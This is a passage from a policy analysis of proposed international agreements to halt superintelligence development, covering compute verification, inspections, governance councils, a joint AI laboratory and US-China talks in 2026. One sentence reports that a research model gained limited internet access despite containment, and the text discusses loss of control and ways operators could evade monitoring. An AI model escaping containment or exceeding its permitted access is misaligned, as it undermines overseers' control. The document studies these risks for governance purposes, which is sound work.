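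The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out by accident, the software usually raises constant alarms, which alert the inspectors to the problem. But if the operator has corrupted the recording, the software can miss forbidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would need to control the recording process closely and test the software regularly afterwards.

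#### Taps on the network

Another approach is to monitor the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable to the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country would receive only the fingerprints, but it could later ask the operator for the data behind some of them. A secure facility would check that data without showing it to the inspectors.

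The design doesn't need a processor that both countries trust, which is a big advantage when each suspects the other of tampering with hardware. It wouldn't directly stop a secret training run, but it should make it very hard to get the finished model out through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

MIRI has moved in the same direction with its working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps would usually supply the evidence, and guards would make sure that nobody had rewired anything. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.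 This work is still at the design stage. In Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers were planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts but had not settled on a roadmap.

#### Controls inside the chip

Chips that reported on their own work could give inspectors the most detail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an extra processor that would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-protected enclosure and check that the chip followed the rules. Such chips might eventually let inspectors work remotely, so owners would no longer have to move their clusters.

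Today's chips are not secure enough for this. Governments could require software updates that report a chip's location, but these would mainly help against private owners, because a determined state could probably defeat them. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that strong on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the following year and thought development would still take two to five years, plus another year or two to retrofit existing chips. The April 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several mechanisms that still need research and reports that nobody has prototyped a system that would let several parties jointly authorise a training run.

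The legal and security site Lawfare describes mathematical techniques that could let one country prove to another that it ran a particular program on its private data, and share the result, without revealing the data. But producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review from November, measures the computation needed to produce them for inference and small-scale training, and sets out seven problems that researchers must solve before the proofs become practical.

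#### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that states could eventually have six largely independent verification methods, each useful on its own. They also thought that cheaters could probably evade the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. Work since then has produced good results on one chip and detailed designs for whole data centres, but not yet a system that two rival governments have tested in a working data centre.

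An agreement that started now would therefore depend on on-site inspectors, cameras, slow connections and shutdowns. These could still enforce a halt, but people would lose more of the AI services it is meant to allow. Better verification technology would let them keep more of these services, which would also make the agreement easier to accept.

### Challenge inspections and separate national checks

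A country that suspected another of hiding something could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search anyone who left it. The requesting and inspected countries would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

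A limit of twenty visits leaves plenty for following up good intelligence but far too few for a general search. It might also conflict with MIRI's plan to visit every site that uses an unusual amount of power, because a large country would reach the limit very quickly if those visits counted towards it.

The voting rule is a bigger problem. The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a 15-member council approve an inspection by majority vote. That would be a much stronger check, but it is hard to imagine either power letting other countries vote to send inspectors into its military sites.

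MIRI's current draft relies instead on the two powers watching each other, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency to tell it the truth. Each would run its own verification programme with its own satellites, hackers and spies, and the technical body would have to give both powers everything it learned, unfiltered. All members would promise not to interfere with each other's surveillance or conceal anything from it, a rule Scher and colleagues took from the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

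These programmes make the veto less damaging. If American satellites photographed a suspicious building and China refused to let anyone in, the refusal would be evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that governments can presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, as they do with nuclear inspections. But a presumption is weaker than proof, and a government deciding how to respond would much rather know what was in the building.

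### How nuclear and chemical inspections compare

Nuclear inspectors already work on the scale that monitoring large data centres would require. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Some private businesses also already have permanent inspectors, since the US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

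Forbidden AI training is harder to detect than missile production. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside each other's former missile factories and weighed or x-rayed the vehicles that came out. This worked because missiles are large and recognisable. A chip looks the same whether it is running an existing model or training a forbidden one, so AI inspectors would have to get much closer to secrets that companies and governments want to keep.

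MIRI models its challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, which lets members demand access to any site in another member's territory. Nuclear inspectors have relied on national intelligence to find what countries didn't declare. Information from member states led the IAEA to seek a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production, and also helped it investigate Iran's secret enrichment. Both cases support MIRI's decision to build its system around intelligence agencies, but they also show that states have hidden large programmes from inspectors for some time.

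Another option, borrowed from arms control, is to limit only what countries can detect. The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect from abroad. An AI agreement could begin by monitoring only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and lower that threshold as detection improved. This would be much easier to verify than MIRI's version, but an unmonitored cluster just below the threshold could still exceed MIRI's training limit in little more than a day.

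## The stability phase: who would govern AI internationally

In *A Narrow Path*, the stability phase would establish who sets and revises the limits that inspectors enforce, and who settles disputes. It also includes a joint research body called GUARD, which would do advanced AI work that other developers had to give up. One early reader on LessWrong described the core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a focus on long-term international stability and a ban on competitors.

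MIRI's draft agreement has no equivalent of GUARD. Its governing bodies exist to keep the halt in place, and the draft describes them in enough detail for a reader to trace how they would make a decision.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would give the final say to an Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. The Council would set overall policy, adopt the budget, and approve challenge inspections.

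The Council would also appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work. The Director-General could serve at most two four-year terms. The agency would start with seven divisions. Two would track chips and check how people use them, one would decide which research to restrict, one would collect information from governments and whistleblowers, and one would test models. The other two would handle administration and legal compliance.

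Other countries could join the agreement, but they would get a seat on the Council only if its members agreed. The Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, without giving them a vote.

The draft makes its details easier to change than its principles. The technical body could update most definitions and procedures unless a Council member vetoed the update. A fundamental change would need a formal amendment approved by both powers. Even the review conferences, held every three years, couldn't amend the agreement if either power objected.

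*Article III* of the earlier draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It* would distribute power much more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical staff organised in almost the same way, but under a very different council.

| | MIRI's agreement | If Anyone Builds It's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
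| Votes needed | All council members | A majority, or two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General |
| Role of other members | No vote on the council's decisions | One vote each on policy, the budget and the elected seats |
| Who pays | Council members | All members, on a scale derived from UN dues |

### How each body would lower a threshold

Suppose the technical staff test a model from a monitored training run and find that a new method has made the 10²⁴ FLOP limit five times too high. Under both drafts, the Director-General could use emergency powers to cut the limit to 2 × 10²³ FLOP for 30 days.

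In MIRI's version, the United States and China would then both have to approve the new limit, or the old one would return. In the other draft, the council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides, so as few as six states could keep the new limit in place over the objections of both the United States and China.

*A Narrow Path* begins with national regulators that each set their own thresholds. Until an international body could coordinate them, somebody would have to persuade each regulator separately, and the last country to act would be the most attractive place to train a model that other countries had restricted.

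The majority vote is the better rule in theory, because no single country could block an urgent change. But a country that trains most of the world's leading models could ignore the result or leave, and the limit would then have little effect. MIRI's rule at least guarantees that the two countries with the most to give up have accepted any lasting change.

Under MIRI's rule, the looser limit comes back if the Council is merely slow, and delay is most likely when the two governments are already quarrelling. The draft could avoid this weakness by keeping the tighter limit until both governments agreed to relax it. But that would give an appointed official so much power over them that they would probably refuse to sign.

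Other members would have trouble judging whether a change was justified. According to MIRI, details of the model tests would stay secret unless the Director-General decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. The secrecy is sensible because the details might show people how to build a stronger model, but a country could have to stop a training run based only on a summary.

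### From MAGIC to GUARD

GUARD grew out of the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a single laboratory that Hausenloy, Miotti and a third co-author proposed in 2023. They suggested that only MAGIC be allowed to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold MIRI chose two years later for its ban. Members would order cloud providers to block larger runs everywhere else.

The laboratory's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the best in the world at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and whose limits they could prove. They would build more capable systems slowly, and only after matching existing models with provably safe ones. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

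Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would have no internet connection. Researchers would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral, stable country such as Singapore as the site.

Members would share the laboratory's results, starting with specialised scientific tools like AlphaFold. If the laboratory later produced general systems that it judged safe enough, members would share the economic gains from those too. Sharing these benefits gives countries with no leading AI company a reason to support the moratorium, because they would get more from a shared laboratory than from a race they can't win.

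In *Taking control*, Miotti presented MAGIC as a way to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. *A Narrow Path* keeps the idea under the name GUARD.

In his June 2026 article on a treaty, Miotti doesn't mention a joint laboratory, and he writes that no technical solution is in sight that would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. The article is short and written for general readers, so the omission doesn't show that ControlAI has dropped GUARD, and GUARD was never a plan for building superintelligence during the halt. But if no solution is in sight, it is harder to explain what a laboratory with a special exemption would safely build.

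### Would an international laboratory be any safer?

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their plan and reject it. They write that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A model that escapes human control is just as dangerous whether many governments own it or one company does.

Hausenloy and colleagues justify the exemption by arguing that a monopoly removes the pressure to cut corners. Safer designs are likely to be slower and less profitable, so a company that adopts them loses to one that doesn't. MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could accept these disadvantages, and it would be required to stop when it couldn't prove safety.

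The point about competition is a good one, and MIRI itself blames the race for leaving companies so little time to work on safety. But the rest of the answer depends on what the laboratory accepts as proof. Miotti has admitted that nobody has yet bounded a general system, so a strict laboratory would never get past existing capabilities, and MIRI would have little to object to. A laboratory that accepted weaker evidence would be taking the risk that the halt is meant to prevent. Its members might well push it to accept weaker evidence, since they would have given up their own AI industries and would want something in return.

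Isolation helps, but a laboratory can't rely on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's research model gained limited internet access even though the company had strong reasons to contain it.

A leak from the laboratory could also weaken the halt elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that one promising line of safety research, getting the same abilities out of smaller opaque models, would make the largest existing models much more powerful if the methods got out. A single leak could therefore make every compute threshold in the world too high. MIRI would restrict research on algorithms because of this danger.

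Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that concentrating the research has another drawback, because a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one institution. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although each additional site would also need guarding.

A commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought that industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could raise money by selling shares and charging subscriptions for its models. This would probably win some support, but GUARD would then have to please customers and protect its share price, which would bring back much of the pressure that a monopoly removes.

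*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a more careful exemption. It would allow very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. This answers MIRI's main objection in principle, but applying the rule would require someone to distinguish a very high risk from an extreme one before the system existed, which nobody can do reliably yet.

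MIRI's position is less absolute than its criticism suggests. Its technical body could make exceptions to the training limits, including for safety research. Scher and colleagues also mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the halt. MIRI and ControlAI can therefore both imagine an international project to build powerful AI. ControlAI would set one up while the alignment problem is still unsolved, whereas MIRI would wait until researchers had a record of solving such problems.

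MIRI has the better argument about building more capable models. The case for sharing safety research is much stronger, because sharing it doesn't require anyone to hold a monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares an international AI monopoly to the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to the paper, a monopoly on AI would probably meet some of the same obstacles, but joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

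### The power of the overseers

An institution that can stop AI development anywhere could use that power for other purposes. Under MIRI's agreement, any training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A Brazilian hospital training a diagnostic model above that threshold would have to satisfy two foreign governments and give the technical body supervised access to its data.

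Brazil couldn't easily avoid this by staying out, because the draft would deny non-members any AI chips or chip factories that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Brazil also couldn't expect much from a complaint. The Executive Council may arbitrate disputes, but it acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

The two vetoes prevent some abuses. Neither power could use the technical body against the other, and each would watch closely for an attempt. Other countries lack this protection. If both governments wanted to keep a third country from developing a competitive AI industry, they could deny its applications on safety grounds, and the evidence would probably be secret.

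Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as realistic. The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement can work without them, and a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties must approve changes. The draft leaves room for other members, and countries would negotiate over who got a seat.

If each new member also got a veto, though, adding members would make the Council slower. Suppose each member independently had a 90% chance of approving an urgent change. The vote would be unanimous 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five, and 21% with fifteen. Real governments don't decide independently, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a larger council would need majority voting, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept.

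MIRI answers the broader charge that the agreement enables authoritarianism the same way it answers critics of its research ban, by arguing that an unregulated race could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. A halt would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this.

The reply assumes that the superintelligence would obey the people who built it. MIRI considers this unlikely, so by its reasoning a race would more likely end in extinction than in tyranny. But the reply should carry weight with people who think alignment will be easy, since they have the most reason to fear whoever builds superintelligence first, even if they have the least reason to fear extinction.

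MIRI's reply is less convincing as a defence of this particular agreement. Stopping the race doesn't require a council of two, since the fifteen-member draft would stop it as well. The reply supports a halt, but the only argument for giving two countries control over it is that they wouldn't join otherwise. That is probably true, but it is a reason to limit what the Council can do to everyone else. The agreement could, for example, let other members appeal to an independent panel when the inspectors refuse a training run.

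A joint laboratory such as GUARD or MAGIC would make the problem worse because, unlike an inspection agency that can stop others from building AI, it would own AI that nobody else was allowed to have. Hausenloy and colleagues promise to distribute the benefits fairly, but they say little about who would decide what the laboratory's systems do. They also accept that security may require limiting who takes part in the research. A country could then receive its share of the medicines and profits without any influence over the world's most powerful AI.

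### What exists in late 2026

The IAEA had existed for more than a decade when governments needed inspectors for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no equivalent agency, so either a treaty would have to create one or governments would have to build one from weaker institutions.

The most useful of these is the network of national AI safety institutes. The British and American testing bodies have already assessed a Chinese model together, which is close to what MIRI's technical body would do. But Britain and the United States are allies, and neither body can order a developer to stop. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once such institutes determined that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Each institute answers to its own government, though, so a government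 that wanted to continue could pressure its experts to find the risks acceptable.

The United Nations offers much broader membership. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that a UN panel of 40 experts convened in February 2026 to give national policymakers evidence on possible AI regulations. The panel published its first findings shortly before the inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Another conference is due to work towards international regulation in May 2027.

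Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

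None of this amounts to a halt, and Guterres has no power to make states meet his deadline. But common verification methods would help any later agreement, because inspectors from different countries can't compare results if they measure different things.

The Barbados summit also showed how unpopular a council of two might be. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which is hard to reconcile with requiring American and Chinese approval for medium-sized training runs. Participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. This proposal would fit MIRI's plan, because MIRI already wants smaller clusters to move into shared, monitored buildings, and regional pools could be set up that way from the start.

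The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron's office published on 9 November, has fewer supporters, but they include some of the leading companies. Six countries signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In the text, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces, the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

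*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Those absences matter more than the weak wording. Governments can strengthen a declaration later, but an agreement to halt AI development needs the countries where most of that development happens. The US government has so far preferred an approach focused mainly on self-regulation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought together several leading executives, who signed an agreement with that focus.

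The United States and China, the two governments that MIRI would put in charge, appear to be in contact. Greminger (2026) said in July at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that they were apparently exploring guardrails, particularly ways to keep malign actors from getting the most advanced models. He pointed out that states with fundamentally different world views had recently agreed on UN treaties on cybercrime and the oceans.

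An agreement to keep powerful models away from criminals would be much easier to reach than a halt, because neither government would have to slow down. American and Chinese officials would still have to agree on which models are dangerous and share some information about how they protect them. MIRI's staged route begins with such exchanges, and the two countries could start them without waiting for the UN or the countries that signed in Paris.

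## Keeping states and rogue groups from breaking the agreement

Inspectors can report cheating by a country but have no power to stop it. Governments will keep to a halt only if they think breaking it would be worse for them than complying. That judgment depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, what they expect their rivals to do, and what the penalty would be.

### When it pays to halt

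A simple game between two states, with invented numbers, illustrates how these things interact. Suppose that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case each state loses *C*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that builds it gains *W* and the other gets zero. If neither builds it, both get zero.

If a state goes ahead while its rival halts, either a catastrophe follows, with probability *p* and harm *C*, or the state wins a benefit *W*. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*. Halting is better when this is negative, that is, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *C*). If *W* is 1 and *C* is 9, the cut-off is 10%. For a government that considers the catastrophe 99 times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 1%.

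If the rival races, halting no longer prevents the catastrophe. A state that halts anyway has an expected payoff of −*pC*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *C* is the harm it would do. If the state races too, with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −*pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*/2, where *W* is the value of winning. Racing is better for any *p* below 100%, so even a government that put the danger at 90% would race.

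This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but competition probably adds some because it leaves both sides less time for safety. If *p* is 20% with one racer, joining the race is still the best reply if doing so raises the risk to 23%, but not if the risk rises to 25%. A government that dreaded its rival's victory would accept a larger increase.

Leaving that extra danger aside, two governments that both put *p* above the cut-off could settle into either a joint halt or a race, depending on how far they trust each other. Halting is the better choice for a government if it thinks the probability that its rival has really halted is above (1 − *p*)*W* / (2*pC* − (1 − *p*)*W*). With the same *W* and *C*, that gives:

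| Government's estimate of *p* | Confidence it needs that the rival has halted |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 11% | 82% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 6% |

Verification therefore matters most for governments just above the cut-off. A very frightened government would halt even on weak evidence, and a government that thinks the danger is small would not halt whatever inspectors found.

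Now suppose the leaders disagree, and one puts *p* at 20% and the other at 5%. The second would race even if it knew the first had halted. The first would expect this and race too, though it would much prefer that both stopped. Perfect verification wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the rival was racing. Either the second leader has to change its mind about *p*, or somebody has to make racing less attractive. The second leader expects to gain 0.5 by racing against a rival that halts, so if a cheat has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be worth more than the whole prize to deter it.

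Scher and colleagues argue that the incentives to break the agreement are illusory because everyone loses a race to superintelligence. The penalties in MIRI's draft exist mainly to deter leaders who don't believe this.

### From export controls to air strikes

The draft's mildest measure is to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment away from countries that haven't joined. A member that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the suspected member would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

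Protective actions include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, chip seizures, and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a member could skip those steps in an emergency. Any member could act on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first.

The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker would also have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or force a change of regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

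Treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because written rules may prevent abuse. Both reasons are sensible, but the rules are weaker than they look because the Council would review an action only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

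The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission intends to build superintelligence. This would apply to a university that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though dozens of existing models used at least that much. The proportionality rule ought to protect the university from an air strike, but a government looking for a pretext could cite the treaty.

Sanctions may also be too slow. A country that openly broke the agreement could train a model on the chips it had already declared. At the speed MIRI assumes for its monitoring deadlines, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in 12 days. The model might be far from superintelligent, but the country would have it long before sanctions did much damage.

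MIRI concedes that letting countries keep their chips could make the breakout time (how long a violator needs to produce a forbidden system) too short. Without existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more. The draft lets countries keep them so that people can go on using today's AI, but cyberattacks and air strikes may then be the only penalties fast enough to stop a violator.

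Strikes on data centres might work against a small country. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and if either were struck, its leaders wouldn't know whether more strikes were coming, so a promise not to retaliate probably wouldn't hold. The threat of a strike might still deter cheating, but each government could reasonably doubt that the other would risk a nuclear war over a data centre. If the evidence of cheating were wrong, the attacker would have risked that war over a violation that never happened.

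Scher and colleagues mention gentler options they left out of the draft. The two powers could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if its owner left the agreement.

The licences look most promising, because letting one lapse is much less provocative than bombing a building. But secure chips of this kind are still years away. A government might also refuse a renewal over an ordinary trade dispute, cutting off AI services that the other country's economy relied on.

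### Leaving the agreement

The draft would let a member withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. The member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members would check that it could no longer build dangerous AI. They could still take protective action against it after it left.

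MIRI knows of no treaty with such strict exit terms. Without these terms, a country could benefit from the halt for years and then leave with its data centres intact. But a country that leaves to build superintelligence has the least reason to obey them. A country that leaves for a better reason, such as evidence that its rival was cheating, would lose the AI that its hospitals and businesses depended on, and that rival might have a veto over where the chips went.

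### The arms-control record

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept testing despite UN sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. The treaty has still been useful, because the world can survive a few more nuclear states. MIRI thinks the world could not survive even one superintelligence, so an AI agreement only as effective as this treaty would fail.

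In the most encouraging case here, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Force has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet in June 2025 Israel and then the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. The confrontation was continuing in November 2026, when CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) appeared next to a link to live coverage of an "Iran War".

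After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to let UN inspectors oversee the destruction of its weapons of mass destruction, and its failure to cooperate led to a bombing campaign in 1998. MIRI's account leaves out the 2003 invasion, which is at least as relevant. The United States and its allies invaded on the grounds that Iraq still had such weapons, then found no stockpiles. MIRI's draft would let a single member make the same kind of judgement about a data centre, which looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

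The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest parallel to an agreement led by two rivals. It was supposed to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either. Nobody could force them to return. But the treaty survived for 32 years, longer than the halt in *A Narrow Path* would need to last. The two powers could also tolerate its collapse, because each still had enough nuclear weapons to deter the other.

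On this record, sanctions and strikes can delay a determined government, but agreements last mainly while their members want them to.

### Enforcing a halt inside China

Even if China's leaders wanted to comply, companies and officials below them might not. One participant in a 2025 exercise to find flaws in *A Narrow Path* examined the incentives of the people in China who would have to carry out the plan.

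The plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which is unrealistic in a one-party state. Chinese regulators already enforce AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow state or Party priorities. In one hypothetical scenario in the analysis, a regulator overlooks an under-reported training run, then a rigged test, until a leading company has made substantial progress toward superintelligence. The analysis suggests copying how China regulates its civil nuclear industry, where regulators belong to Party-led ministries but have technical expertise and work alongside international inspectors.

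Local officials in China win promotion through growth and investment, so their interests can differ from the central government's. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Provincial officials might also protect an AI company that brought jobs and prestige. Central inspections could help with AI too, and an international agency could offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let it monitor them tactfully.

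Companies might also evade the rules without official help. A company could train several models below the compute threshold on smuggled chips, then combine them into a stronger one. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo built apps that exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data, and its internal overseers were too weak to prevent it. The analysis recommends building security features into chips, regularly recording a model's weights during training, and using the Communist Party committees that already exist inside technology firms.

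These examples come from other industries, so they show how enforcement could fail rather than how likely it is to fail for AI. Beijing would presumably watch a handful of leading AI companies more closely than thousands of polluting factories. Remedies such as stronger Party control would make it harder for a company to cheat against Beijing's wishes, but would also make it easier for Beijing to organise cheating itself.

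China's government may have less reason to comply as the country learns to make its own advanced chips. The analysis therefore proposes offering rewards from the start as well as threatening sanctions. China could get advanced chips with built-in controls, a senior role in GUARD, access to the best safety-tested models, and a share of the profits from any safe AGI.

Current US policy is using up some of this leverage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new US restrictions in November on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

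If he is right, the threat of losing foreign chips could still work for a while. But a government that already can't get the best chips has less to lose by breaking an agreement. To use chips as an incentive, the United States might first have to relax its controls, and China would have to trust it not to tighten them again.

### Obstacles in the United States

The 2025 analysis warned against treating China as the only problem and suggested that the United States and its AI companies might be the bigger obstacle for now. President Trump's statements since then support this. In September 2026, he said he wasn't worried at all that AI would cause human extinction, according to 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), which relays a report by CNBC. He was worried about losing the race to China, and put the US lead at about a year. He also called AI safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's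 *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

For a leader who believes this, no amount of verification makes halting worthwhile (the top row of the table). People who build the technology are often much more worried. Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. More than 1,300 employees of the leading Western AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

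Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump has signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes RAND's advice that the United States spend money now to preserve its "Freedom of Action", because nobody knows which strategy will turn out best. This advice is hard to reconcile with a treaty designed to remove some options. But a government that wanted to keep its options open could still fund verification research, since it can't choose a halt later without a way to verify it.

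The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so the Democrats' victories in November don't come close to guaranteeing one. A president could avoid that vote by making a less formal agreement, but the next president could easily abandon it. Chinese negotiators have good reason to worry about this after the United States left both the INF Treaty and the Iran deal.

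### What the two governments said in late 2026

Trump and China's President Xi Jinping have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that they agreed to set up the channel at the White House in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the talks will focus on superintelligence.

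According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen that the governments would use the dialogue to alert each other directly to serious incidents and compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

Trump's position in Shenzhen was mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he told the leaders' meeting on 19 November that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on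 superintelligence* (2026).

The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition and that US companies still needed to stay ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These talks look like the early stages of MIRI's route, which also begins with a joint declaration and direct communication between officials. An alert system might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But nothing the two leaders have announced would limit how powerful an AI system either country may build.

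The strongest sign of concern in Beijing is an essay that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

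China's official AI safety framework, which the government updated in September, also names loss of control as a risk. This is some evidence that Chinese leaders have considered the danger. But leading Chinese companies are moving toward AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

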